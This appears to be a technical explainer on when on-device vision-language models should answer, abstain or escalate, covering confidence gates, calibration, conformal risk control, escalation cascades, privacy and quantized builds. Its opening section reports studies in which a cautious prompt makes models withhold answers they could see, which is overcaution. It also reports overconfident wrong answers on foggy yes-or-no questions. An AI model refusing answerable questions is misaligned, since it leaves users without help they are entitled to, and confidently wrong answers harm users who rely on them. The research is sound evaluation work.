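An instruction that allows the model to abstain adds only a few dozen tokens to the prompt. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) measured the effect of such an instruction on three open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights in *When Safety Overrides Vision*. They drew 2,000 questions from each of three tests: VQAv2, GQA (questions about how objects relate) and POPE (whether an object is in the picture). The default prompt asked for a concise answer based on the image. The cautious version told the model to avoid unsupported claims and "Answer only when the evidence is clearly visible in the image."

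| Abstention rate, default → cautious | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 32% | 0 → 28% | 0 → 56% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0 → 13% | 0 → 3% | 0 → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44% | 4 → 40% | 6 → 36% |

The paper labels these rates as percentages, but values such as 0.32 are fractions. The same values appear elsewhere beside the shares of right and wrong answers, and the three add up to 1.

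A reply counted as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "not visible" or "unclear". This probably inflates the POPE figures. When asked whether there was a car in one image, Qwen3-VL answered "No" under the default prompt and "Not visible" under the cautious one. The second reply counted as an abstention, though it may also have meant that there was no car.

Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models often decline questions whose answers they can still see. The models had answered the same questions about the same images under the default prompt. The researchers also blurred each image heavily and measured how much the score of the reply's first word changed. The score changed for abstentions as well as answers, so the image still influenced the model when it abstained. But the first word of an abstention is part of the abstention, so this test doesn't show that the model could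 read the right answer.

The researchers got stronger evidence from an intervention. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activity when it abstained and when it answered, then subtracted that difference while the model was replying. The last column of the table below uses the hypothetical penalties from the tablet example, 20 for a wrong answer and 4 for an abstention.

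| Qwen3-VL-8B, cautious prompt | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 63% | 32% | 5% | 228 |
| VQAv2, abstention suppressed | 81% | 9% | 10% | 236 |
| GQA | 53% | 28% | 19% | 492 |
| GQA, abstention suppressed | 63% | 5% | 32% | 660 |

On VQAv2, abstentions fell by 23 points and right answers rose by 18, so the model had been withholding many correct answers. On GQA, the same drop in abstentions added more wrong answers than right ones. With these penalties, the cautious prompt scores the same as the alternative on VQAv2 and clearly better on GQA. A high abstention rate on clear photos is a reason to check the withheld answers, but it doesn't prove that the model abstains too often.

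The wording of the option and the form of the question also matter. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photos and asked five models with 2 to 5 billion weights, including the phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B, about an object marked with a red box. Visibility in the fog is the distance at which a black object nearly disappears.

| Gemma 4 E2B | Which of four objects? 7.8 m visibility | Same, 1.95 m | Is it a [name]? 7.8 m visibility | Same, 1.95 m |
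|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it must answer | 36% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| Average token probability | 82% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Average stated confidence | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | 92% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Chooses "I don't know" | 91% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma abstained when it should have when choosing among four objects, but it almost never abstained on yes-or-no questions, and in the thickest fog it answered "no" nearly every time. A blind user who asks whether an illegible label carries an alcohol warning may therefore get a confident "no". An app could ask the model to read out the warnings instead, though Fauzan and Surya did not test this.

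The wording of the abstention option made little difference for Gemma but a lot for Qwen3-VL-2B. On four-option questions at 7.8 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained 85 percent of the time when the option named the reason for abstaining and 53 percent of the time when it was "I don't know". SmolVLM2-2.2B chose the option that named the reason on 96 percent of clear photos, so that option is useless for that model.

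A missing detail is harder still. In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on unanswerable questions and on answerable ones with a distracting flaw. Qwen3-VL-2B scored about 8 out of 100 on open-ended questions that depended on hidden, out-of-frame or otherwise uncertain details, and 36 on questions it should have answered in part. A developer has to test on both unanswerable and answerable questions, since an instruction that improves one score can lower the other.

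### Reading the model's confidence

Using token probability takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates it, but the software has to expose it. The average over a whole reply can be high even when an important token is doubtful. If nine tokens have a probability of 99 percent and the digit of the dose has 55 percent, the average is almost 95 percent. For a dose, the gate should use the lowest probability among the digits, the decimal point and the unit.

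This signal can work well when the damage is mild. In Ferdous's test, the token probabilities of Qwen2-VL-2B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions, but only 0.62 in severe darkness. Many of the high figures are based on only a few errors, since the model got just one of the 100 clean photos wrong. Fauzan and Surya found a similar decline in fog, where Gemma's AUROC fell from 0.94 at 62.5 meters to 0.86 at 15.6 meters and 0.54 at 1.95 meters. The signal therefore fails when the user needs it most. In some builds, such as the 4-bit Qwen model that Erol tested, it is close to 100 percent for every answer.

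Having the model reason step by step before answering can make its token probabilities less useful for deciding whether to answer. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), six of the eight models with available token probabilities were at or near 100 percent confidence at every level of corruption when they reasoned first. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes its final tokens, so those tokens repeat it.

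Asking the model to state its confidence uses a few more tokens and gives the gate much less information. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87 and 90 percent in each of Ferdous's 19 conditions. Ferdous's other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of five pilot attempts. Fauzan and Surya told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, but in the thickest fog its stated confidence averaged 96 percent, and 22 percent of its answers were right.

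Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree takes the most computation of any option. Ten samples can take up to ten times as long as one, although the phone may be able to process the photo once and reuse the result. Sampling also misses errors that the model repeats every time, as in the speech study by Nesterenko and colleagues.

A probe on the model's hidden states takes very little compute to run, typically a few thousand multiplications. The work is in labeling the training data and retraining the probe for each build. The app also needs access to the hidden states, so in practice the developer must ship the model with the app. The speech probe predicted only whether the model would invent an answer. Probes on image models can also help predict why an answer will be wrong.

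### Cannot see or does not know

Retaking the photo helps only if the photo caused the error. If the woman with the tablets asks whether they are safe with alcohol, and the model has read the drug's name correctly but has no information about the drug, a sharper photo won't improve the answer.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. They used 6,979 factual questions about photos of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, after removing questions that any of the models could answer with a blank image.

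The experiment first checked whether the model recognized the subject. The model had to say "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong names of the same kind. If it passed, it was asked the factual question. If it answered incorrectly, it was asked again with the name in the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

To create photos too damaged for the model to recognize, the researchers took photos it had recognized and degraded them in four steps, applying all four kinds of damage at each step.

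| Level | Blur (width in pixels) | Noise (standard deviation) | JPEG quality | Size before enlarging again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 25 | 60 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 35 | 45 | 60% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 45 | 35 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 60 | 25 | 40% |

After each step of damage to the photo, the researchers asked the model about the right name again and kept the first version on which it failed. The model had recognized the undamaged photo, so the damage caused the failure.

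Missing knowledge was common even with clear photos. The models recognized the species but lacked the requested fact in 51 to 64 percent of the plant and animal questions, compared with about 37 percent for the other subjects. An app that asked for another photo whenever an error was likely would often waste the user's time.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the cause before the model began its answer. The best probe for distinguishing photos that were too damaged from photos of subjects the model didn't know used the hidden state at the last image token. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 97, where 100 is perfect and random guessing gets about 31. A classifier using the probabilities of the answer's tokens scored 59.

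The score of 97 is less impressive than it looks because every photo in the first group was artificially damaged and every photo in the second was intact, so a probe could score well just by detecting blur and noise. A simple sharpness check might do nearly as well. The study doesn't show that the probe can distinguish harmful blur from harmless blur, or that it would recognize glare or bad framing. Probes were much worse at predicting whether the model lacked a fact or knew it but failed to recall it from the photo. The best one scored 53.5, against 49.8 for guessing.

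Vo and colleagues used the predictions to choose a remedy, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then carried out. A phone without a connection needs different ones.

| What happened | Remedy in the study | Remedy on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| The damage made the subject unrecognizable | GPT-5 repairs the photo | Ask for a retake |
| The model doesn't recognize the subject in a clear photo | GPT-5 identifies it | Escalate, or abstain if offline |
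| The model answers correctly only when told the name | GPT-5 puts the name in the question | Have the model name the subject, then ask again |
| The model is wrong even when told the name | GPT-5 supplies facts | Escalate, or abstain if offline |

Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, and most of the gain usually came from the added facts. The gains are measured against the models' unaided answers, so they combine the benefit of GPT-5's help with the benefit of choosing the right remedy. Repairing a photo of a medicine label would also be dangerous, because an image generator could draw a clear "5 mg" where the dose was illegible in the original.

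Without a probe, a phone can still make a rough distinction. If the input checks find damage and the user wants something read, the phone should ask for a retake. If the photo is clear but confidence is low, it should escalate or abstain. If a retake improves sharpness but not confidence, more photos are unlikely to help.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration with a single number, T. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each option i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T:

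pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose "5 mg" has a logit of 4 and "0.5 mg" has a logit of 1. At a temperature of T = 1, the model gives "5 mg" a probability of 95 percent. Dividing the logits by T = 2 shrinks the gap between them from 3 to 1.5 and lowers the probability to 82 percent. Changing T doesn't reorder the options, so the model's answer is still "5 mg".

To find T, the developer runs the model on labeled photos it was not trained on and saves the logits. A short search then finds the T that gives the right answers the highest probability overall, usually by minimizing the average of −log p for the right answer. The phone uses that T from then on, with no noticeable extra computation.

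A temperature fitted on clean photos can worsen calibration on degraded ones. Ferdous fitted T = 0.5 on clean photos, where the model was right 99 percent of the time but only about 90 percent confident. This T doubles the log-odds of the confidence, which raises 90 percent to almost 99 percent. It cut calibration error on clean photos from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness, where the model was already far too confident. The developer can fit a separate T for dark photos and use the exposure check to choose which T to apply, but no T can help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

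### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an average loss below a set limit. It doesn't need accurate probabilities, only a score and a labeled set of calibration photos. It works as follows:

1. Define the loss for each photo. Here it is 1 if the phone shows a wrong dose, and 0 if it shows the right dose or declines.
2. Choose a limit α, such as 2 percent.
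3. Run the model on n calibration photos and record each score and whether the reading was right.
4. For each possible threshold, count the photos k on which the phone would show a wrong dose. Raising the threshold can only lower k.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With 500 photos and a limit of 2 percent, k can be at most 9, because 10/501 is just under 2 percent and 11/501 is over it. The added 1 allows for an error on the next photo.

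The result applies to all photos, including those the phone declines. If the phone answers only 10 percent of photos and gives wrong answers on 2 percent of all photos, 20 percent of its answers are wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard method needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The error rate among answers can rise or fall, because raising the threshold may remove right answers before wrong ones.

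The developer can use a Clopper–Pearson bound to limit selective risk directly. If the phone gives m answers and k are wrong, the 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in m answers would occur only 5 percent of the time. With no errors in 100 answers, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 percent.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this bound to a small image classifier with a 5 percent limit, adjusting the bound for the many thresholds it compared. With 1,000 calibration images, the best gate answered 85 percent of test images and got 2 percent of those wrong. With 250, two of the five scores could not meet the limit at any threshold. Both scores used the distance between an image's internal features and typical examples of its class, and they were more complex than plain confidence but no better.

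### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to degraded input

Both methods assume that the calibration photos and the users' photos come from the same mix of conditions. Answers with a score of 0.9 might be right 98 percent of the time on sharp photos but only 70 percent of the time on dark ones. A threshold set on sharp photos will then let through far more errors on dark ones, and the calculation won't show the increase.

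*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured this with thresholds that let each model answer 90 percent of clean photos.

| Model, 4-bit | Photos | Coverage | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Clean | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Severe darkness | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Severe glare | 65% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Clean | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Severe darkness | 39% | 100% |
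| Qwen2-VL-7B | Severe glare | 44% | 100% |

The smaller model's selective risk rose from 2 to 18 percent in glare. The larger one answered fewer photos, 39 of 100, and made no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7 percent. The two Ferdous studies also differ in how much accuracy the models lost in darkness. The 16-bit 2B model got 60 percent right in the second study and 22 percent in the first, under nominally the same settings. Different prompts or scoring methods may explain the gap.

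AUROC, a standard measure of the score, can miss the problem. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested detectors that find cars with laser scans. Some thresholds chosen in clear weather exceeded their error limit in rain, although AUROC had not fallen. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks cases, so it can hold steady when all the cases become harder together.

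The most direct solution is to recalibrate on labeled photos from the new condition, which restores the guarantee there, according to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026). The developer can instead reweight the existing calibration set. If dark photos make up 5 percent of the set but 20 percent of real use, each one gets four times the weight. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require more calibration data. Weighting also can't help if the set contains no dark photos.

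Using the strictest threshold everywhere is safe but can make the app useless. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on hard questions blocked every easy question, while one set on easy questions let the model answer them all with an error rate of 0.8 percent.

### Setting and checking a threshold

Suppose a developer wants no more than 5 percent of the doses the app reads out to be wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented.

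1. Collect photos that resemble real use, including ones with no dose in the frame, for which any dose is a wrong answer. Add damaged photos until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. The five standard fog levels that many researchers use correspond to 55 to 110 meters of visibility, and Fauzan and Surya's models were still within 5 points of their clean accuracy there. They failed at about 12 to 16 meters.
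2. Split the photos into one set for choosing the threshold and another for checking it. Keep all photos of the same bottle or by the same person in one set, and preferably use one photo per person. Twenty shots of one bottle are not 20 independent tests. Patel and Jung had enough laser frames to reach a verdict, but not enough separate drives.
3. Run the exact build that will ship, with its input checks, and choose a threshold on the first set. Here the developer requires a probability of at least 97 percent for every digit, decimal point and unit.
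4. Run the second set once, and calculate the results separately for each condition.

The cost column uses the tablet example's values of 20 for a wrong dose and 2.9 for a retake. Asking for a retake every time would add up to 1,160 per 400 photos.

| Condition | Photos | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | 95% bound on the error rate | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 400 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | at most 3.9% | 410 | Passes |
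| Blurred | 400 | 160 | 5 | 3.1% | at most 6.5% | 796 | Undecided |
| Dark | 400 | 120 | 18 | 15.0% | at least 9.9% | 1,172 | Fails |

The app can answer when photos are sharp. To be 95 percent confident in all three results together, the developer should calculate each bound at 98.3 percent confidence. This raises the bound for sharp photos to 4.5 percent, which still passes.

The error rate on blurred photos may be within the limit, but 160 answers are too few to show it. If the rate stays at 3.1 percent, the developer needs a little over 400 answers, which would take more than 1,000 blurred photos. Even with no errors, showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 answers. Until the developer has enough answers, the app should ask users to retake blurred photos.

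Dark photos fail on both counts, since answering some of them is slightly worse than asking for a retake every time. The exposure check should catch them before the model runs and ask the user to turn on a light. The developer should also look at the readings the gate withheld. If 90 of the 100 withheld readings of sharp photos were right, a better score could recover many of them. If the developer changes the threshold or the score after seeing these results, the next check needs new photos, because the old ones were used to choose the setting.

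## Handing a case to a larger model or a person

When the gate blocks an answer and the phone has a connection, the app can pass the case to a larger model on a server or to a person. A larger model stores more facts and reasons better, but it gets the same photo. If blur has erased the decimal point on the woman's tablet label, no model can distinguish "0.5 mg" from "5 mg".

### What a larger model can repair

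Suppose the blurred dose looks equally like both readings, and 5 mg is three times as common on labels as the other dose. A model with no other information does best by answering "5 mg", and it will be wrong a quarter of the time. A larger model can't lower that error rate, but it may make the guess more convincing, for instance by adding that 5 mg is a common dose for this drug.

The model can do better if something else in the photo lets it work out the tablet's strength. For example, the drug's name may be legible, and the model may know that the drug comes only in 0.5 mg tablets. The reply should then say that the strength comes from general knowledge and not from the label, so that the user can ask a pharmacist to confirm it.

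Escalation can also avoid damage that the phone's own software does to an input. A phone that shrinks a photo for its small model still has the original, so the app should send the larger model that original or a full-resolution crop of the label.

The benefit of escalating therefore depends on how much more often the larger model is right about the same photo. Let p be the phone model's chance of being right and q the larger model's. If a wrong answer costs W, and the delay and lost privacy cost E, escalating is better than answering when

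(q − p) × W > E

A gate that uses only p will escalate the worst photos, where q is probably low too. With the costs used earlier for the tablets, escalating is better than a retake only if q is above 93 percent, and better than abstaining only if q is above 87.5 percent. On product photos with several flaws, the best server model Garg and colleagues tested fell well short of both figures. A developer should measure q on the photos the gate escalates, because the larger model's accuracy on all photos will usually be higher.

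### Testing knowledge and confidence separately

A low confidence score alone doesn't show whether a larger model could help. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests for knowledge and confidence separately. A small local model tries each question before a larger cloud model or a human expert sees it.

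| Small model's knowledge test | Small model's confidence test | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The small model answers |
| Fail | Pass or fail | The larger model takes the same two tests, and an expert answers if it fails either |
| Pass | Fail | The question goes straight to an expert |

Both tests use several versions of the same model that differ slightly in the weights of the last layer. Confidence, C, is the average probability that the versions give to the top answer. U, the variance of the top probability across versions, measures the model's lack of knowledge. The model passes both tests if C is above one threshold and U is below another.

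Suppose half the versions give "5 mg" a probability of 90 percent and the other half give it 50 percent. C is 70 percent and U is 0.04. If every version gives it 70 percent, C is the same but U is zero. With thresholds of 80 percent for C and 0.02 for U, the system would send the first case to the larger model because the versions disagree, and the second to a person because they agree.

Disagreement between versions of a model suggests a gap in the model's knowledge, which a larger model may be able to fill. If the versions agree but none is confident, the question itself may be ambiguous, and a larger model would face the same ambiguity, as with a photo in which a dose is blurred. On a phone, the user is often the best person to resolve this, because they can take another photo.

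This sorting may be less reliable with real photos. Blur could also make the versions disagree, and the phone would then send the larger model a photo that no model can read. In severe darkness, small models can be confident and wrong, so a bad photo might pass both tests. Hou and colleagues used only written multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, so their results don't show whether either problem would occur with photos. A phone should still check the photo's quality first.

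In their main experiment, the small model had 1.5 billion weights and the larger one 7 billion. The researchers wanted 95 percent confidence that the system's answers would differ from the experts' on at most 30 percent of questions. Neither model met this requirement alone, but the combined system did, and it cost less than sending every question to an expert. However, the researchers set the cost of an expert at 10 and the larger model at 7, whereas a pharmacist's time costs far more than a server request. They also assumed the expert was always right, but a person reading a blurred photo would sometimes be wrong.

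An error limit of 30 percent is much too lax for medicine doses. When the researchers set limits below the larger model's error rate, which was also about 30 percent, the system sent most questions to experts.

The limit holds only if real questions resemble the calibration questions. Hou and colleagues show that a developer can correct for a known difference by subtracting its size from the limit. If dark photos make up 5 percent of the calibration set and 20 percent of real use, and nothing else differs, the developer subtracts 15 points. A 30 percent limit becomes 15 percent, and a 5 percent limit allows no automatic answers.

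### StepGate

Escalation is harder to plan when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as a calendar or email, because a single request can take several steps and some may be much harder than others. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) introduces StepGate, which decides at each step whether to use the small model's proposed action or get another from a larger model. StepGate uses six kinds of signal, illustrated below with invented examples.

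| Signal | What it measures | Warning sign when setting a pill reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | Probabilities of the tokens in the action | "8:00" has a low probability |
| Tool margin | Lead of the chosen tool over the next best | "Create reminder" barely beats "create event" |
| Schema | Whether the action has the right fields and format | The date is missing |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same action | Three attempts give two different times |
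| State | What has happened in the task so far | Two earlier steps failed |
| Risk | What the action could change | The action emails the schedule to someone |

A small statistical model combines the signals into a probability that the action is wrong. Younesi trained it on actions that the small AI model had proposed for other tasks, each labeled right or wrong. Repeated attempts take extra time, so StepGate makes them only if the other signals leave the decision unclear.

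StepGate compares the probability with two thresholds, for example 20 and 50 percent. Below 20 percent, the phone carries out the action. Between 20 and 50 percent, it checks the action locally and may revise it once. Above 50 percent, it sends the case to the larger model. If neither model's action is acceptable, the phone abstains or prompts the user to clarify the request.

Both thresholds are lower for risky actions. Younesi sorted actions into four levels: those that only read information, such as searching a calendar; those that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email; those that affect other people, money or privacy, such as sending the email; and those that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting a file. The lower thresholds apply to the last two levels. An action's level depends on its details as well as the tool used, since sharing a file with a stranger is riskier than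 renaming it. A low probability of error is never enough to authorize an action, because separate fixed rules can still block it or require the user to confirm.

Younesi tested StepGate on 100 scripted tasks that took 4.1 steps on average. The small model had 1.5 billion weights, and a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights stood in for a server model.

| Method | Tasks completed | Actions correct | Actions sent to the larger model |
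|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 70.5% | 0% |
| One decision for the whole task | 57% | 77.1% | 30% |
| Random escalation | 60% | 78.2% | 30% |
| Escalation when repeated attempts disagree | 66% | 82.6% | 38% |
| StepGate | 69% | 84.0% | 30% |
| Larger model only | 82% | 91.0% | 100% |

StepGate completed 21 more tasks than the small model alone, but random escalation accounts for 12 of those. The remaining 9-point gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.108; 95 percent confidence interval −0.6 to 18.8 points). StepGate did significantly better than deciding once, at the start of the task, whether to escalate, probably because problems that appear later can't affect that decision.

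The stricter rule for risky actions has even less support. In a separate test of 52 single-step tasks, StepGate carried out two wrong actions at the two highest risk levels, compared with eight for the small model alone. When Younesi removed the risk signal but escalated the same number of steps, the success rate stayed at 82.7 percent and StepGate made one more risky error. A developer may still want the rule because risky errors do more harm, but this experiment is too small to show that the rule works.

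Token probabilities alone predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.565, compared with 0.829 for all the signals combined. An agent's gate therefore needs to assess the action as well as the model's confidence.

Escalation also helped less when the local model was better. A model with 3 billion weights completed 88.5 percent of the single-step tasks alone, close to the larger model's 92.3 percent, but it used about 6 GB of memory, compared with 3 GB for the 1.5-billion-weight model. Both local models are too large for most phone apps, so a developer would have to quantize them and recalibrate the gate.

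All the tasks used clean text. The larger model's advantage could be much smaller with a blurred photo, since the blur would cause some of the errors in both models. Even in Younesi's tests, the larger model fixed some kinds of error far more often than others.

### Limiting reasoning before escalation

Writing out its reasoning before acting can improve a model's action, but it can also make the model's confidence less useful, as the earlier results on token probabilities after reasoning suggest. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) argue in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* that a model often settles on an action early and that its confidence in the action then rises as it keeps reasoning, even if the action is wrong. The gate then doesn't escalate the case because the confidence is high.

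Their system uses a probe to check the model's hidden states every 16 tokens. They trained the probe by stopping the model at many points in its reasoning and recording whether its action would still change. Once the probe indicates that the action has settled, the system ends the reasoning and measures the model's confidence in the action with the geometric mean of token probabilities, as Erol did. In a test that required looking up facts over several steps, the system escalated when that confidence was below about 73 percent.

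The local model had 7 billion weights, and the larger models had 14 or 32 billion. Across tests of programming, fact-finding and planning for a simulated household robot, the system used 43 to 65 percent fewer reasoning tokens than one that reasoned in full before deciding whether to escalate. On the programming problems, full reasoning took an average of 1,166 tokens, and the system used 64 percent fewer. On a phone that writes 10 tokens a second, that would cut the wait from almost two minutes to about 42 seconds.

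On the robot tasks, stopping the reasoning early also led to more completed tasks than full reasoning when both were combined with escalation. Farzaneh and Simeone take this as further evidence that long reasoning causes overconfidence. But stopping early without escalation made results much worse there, so a developer should shorten the reasoning only if the larger model is available.

StepGate uses more signals than Farzaneh and Simeone's system and sends the larger model a summary, but its thresholds come with no statistical guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone choose their two thresholds together, with at least 90 percent confidence that the system meets a minimum success rate and escalates no more than 70 percent of steps. Like Hou and colleagues' limit, this guarantee holds only for tasks like those used in calibration. None of these studies used degraded input.

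The systems also differ in what they do when no threshold passes the statistical test. Hou and colleagues' system sends every question to an expert, while Farzaneh and Simeone's lets the local model reason in full and never escalates. Farzaneh and Simeone call this conservative because it stays within the limit on server calls, but it would be the less safe choice for a medicine app.

### What leaves the phone

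Escalation can expose private information. A photo of a medicine label may show the woman's name and address, and a recording of her pharmacist may include other customers. Younesi's StepGate sends only the current goal, the relevant tools, a short summary, the proposed action with its uncertainty and risk, and any earlier results that the larger model needs.

In the single-step test, this approach exchanged an average of 134.5 tokens per task with the larger model, compared with 475 when the larger model handled everything. Nearly all of the reduction came from escalating fewer tasks, since each escalated task still used about 437 tokens, only 8 percent fewer than 475. The reduction per escalation could be greater in longer tasks, which have more history to leave out. Token count is also a crude measure of privacy, since a name and a diagnosis take only a few tokens.

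*CoSense-LLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes sending only compact codes and redacted details, never the raw sensor data. This could work when the local model has understood the input but lacks a fact. For example, if a phone has correctly read a drug's name from a photo, it can send the name and the question "Can people drink alcohol with this drug?" without the photo.

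Sending only the phone's text description won't work when the phone has misread the input. If the phone describes a blurred label as "5 mg", the larger model can't detect that the label says 0.5 mg. It needs the image, so the app should send a sharp crop of the drug's name and dose, with the location data removed and the patient's name covered. For sound, the app can send the few seconds around the unclear word. It may also be better to leave out the phone's own reading, which could lead the larger model to the same mistake.

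A gate also has to treat private questions differently from difficult ones. *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) describes a system that shares work among several small local models and a cloud model, partly to limit the exposure of sensitive data. But the system's safety check uses the same flag for possible leaks of personal data as for harmful content, and the system sends flagged questions to the cloud whenever it can. An app should instead use the privacy check to decide what to remove and whether to ask the user before sending the question.

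The app should ask for consent before it first sends a photo or recording, and explain who will receive it and whether they will keep it. The user could give standing permission for low-risk items such as food packaging and choose to be asked each time about medicines, letters and bank cards. A blind user may not know what else is in the picture, so the phone should tell her: "This photo also shows an envelope with an address. Send only the label?" If she declines to send anything, the phone should treat escalation as unavailable and choose among its other options.

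### When there is no connection

A phone's own answer doesn't become more reliable when the phone loses its connection. Dahshan and colleagues' system falls back to its local models when it can't reach the cloud. For questions flagged as risky, it declines or gives a safe local reply. For other difficult questions, it gives its best local answer even after rating the local model too uncertain, which a medicine app should not do.

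Asking other nearby devices can help only if disagreement among them can stop the system from accepting an answer. Dahshan and colleagues' system queries up to three small models and accepts an answer if it has at least 30 percent of the weighted votes. With three models, the leading answer always has at least a third of the votes, so the system would accept an answer even if all three disagreed.

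If the question can wait, the phone can save it and send it later. It should encrypt the stored photo, tell the user that no answer has arrived yet, and delete the question when it is no longer useful. For example, a question about tonight's dose is of little use tomorrow morning. When the answer arrives, the phone should also show the original question and the time of the photo, because the user may be holding a different bottle by then.

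If she needs an answer now, the phone can give a partial answer and suggest whom to ask about the rest. It could give her a pharmacist's number, since a call may go through when mobile data doesn't. With no signal at all, she can't call, so the phone could say, "Ask someone nearby to read the number before 'mg' and check for a decimal point." This is more useful than "consult a professional" because it tells the other person what to look for.

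### Handing control back to a driver

A person who looks at the bottle itself has better evidence than one who receives the blurred photo. The same is true of a driver who can see the road when a car's cameras can't. But the driver has to know the cameras are failing and have time to react.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), meets these conditions. FSD relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its preliminary inquiry to an engineering analysis (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The inquiry had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately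 before the crash.

Tesla introduced software to detect degraded cameras after it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. It started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asked Tesla how long FSD takes to detect that something is obscuring its view, to alert the driver and to hand over control. It also asked which conditions FSD can't detect. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in.

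The investigation was still open in August, when NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA had raised concerns about a possible defect but had not yet concluded that one existed or ordered a recall. An engineering analysis is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek.

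The time intervals in NHTSA's letter are useful for any device that hands control to a person. A car traveling at 30 meters per second will reach a stopped truck 150 meters away in five seconds. If the system takes two seconds to detect the glare and another to sound an alert, the driver has two seconds left to understand the problem and brake. Time is similarly limited when smart glasses guide a blind person across a road, but the user can't see the traffic. The developer can measure the delay by gradually covering or fogging the camera and timing how long the glasses take to tell the user to stop.

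## Testing whether a quantized build still behaves like the original

Developers usually evaluate a model at 16 bits and ship a 4-bit copy. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that people apply the original's evaluation to the copy and rarely recheck the copy itself. The copy often answers ordinary questions nearly as well, but it may refuse different requests and abstain on different inputs. A gate threshold chosen for the 16-bit model may also be wrong for the copy.

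### Rounding one group of weights

A 4-bit number can take 16 values. Quantization software splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own 16 levels. If a group's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, sixteen levels spaced 0.1 apart cover the range exactly, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The software stores the number of the level:

level = round((weight − minimum) / step) = round((0.34 + 0.8) / 0.1) = 11

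To use the weight, the phone computes −0.8 + 11 × 0.1 = 0.3. The rounding error is −0.04, and no weight in this group can be off by more than 0.05. Using 8 bits gives 256 levels, which reduces the largest possible error to about 0.003.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 2.2 instead of 0.7, the levels would be 0.2 apart, and 0.34 would become 0.4. Smaller groups limit this damage but take more memory, because each group stores its own minimum and step. At 16 bits each, those two numbers add half a bit per weight in groups of 64 and a full bit in groups of 32.

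The example uses round-to-nearest, the simplest method. Two other common methods first run sample text through the model to see which errors matter most.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the inputs that tend to be largest, scales up the weights that multiply them, and scales down the inputs to match. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, so that 0.34 would be stored as 0.3. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.68, it is stored as 0.7. Because the input is halved, the stored weight acts like 0.35, which is closer to the original than 0.3.

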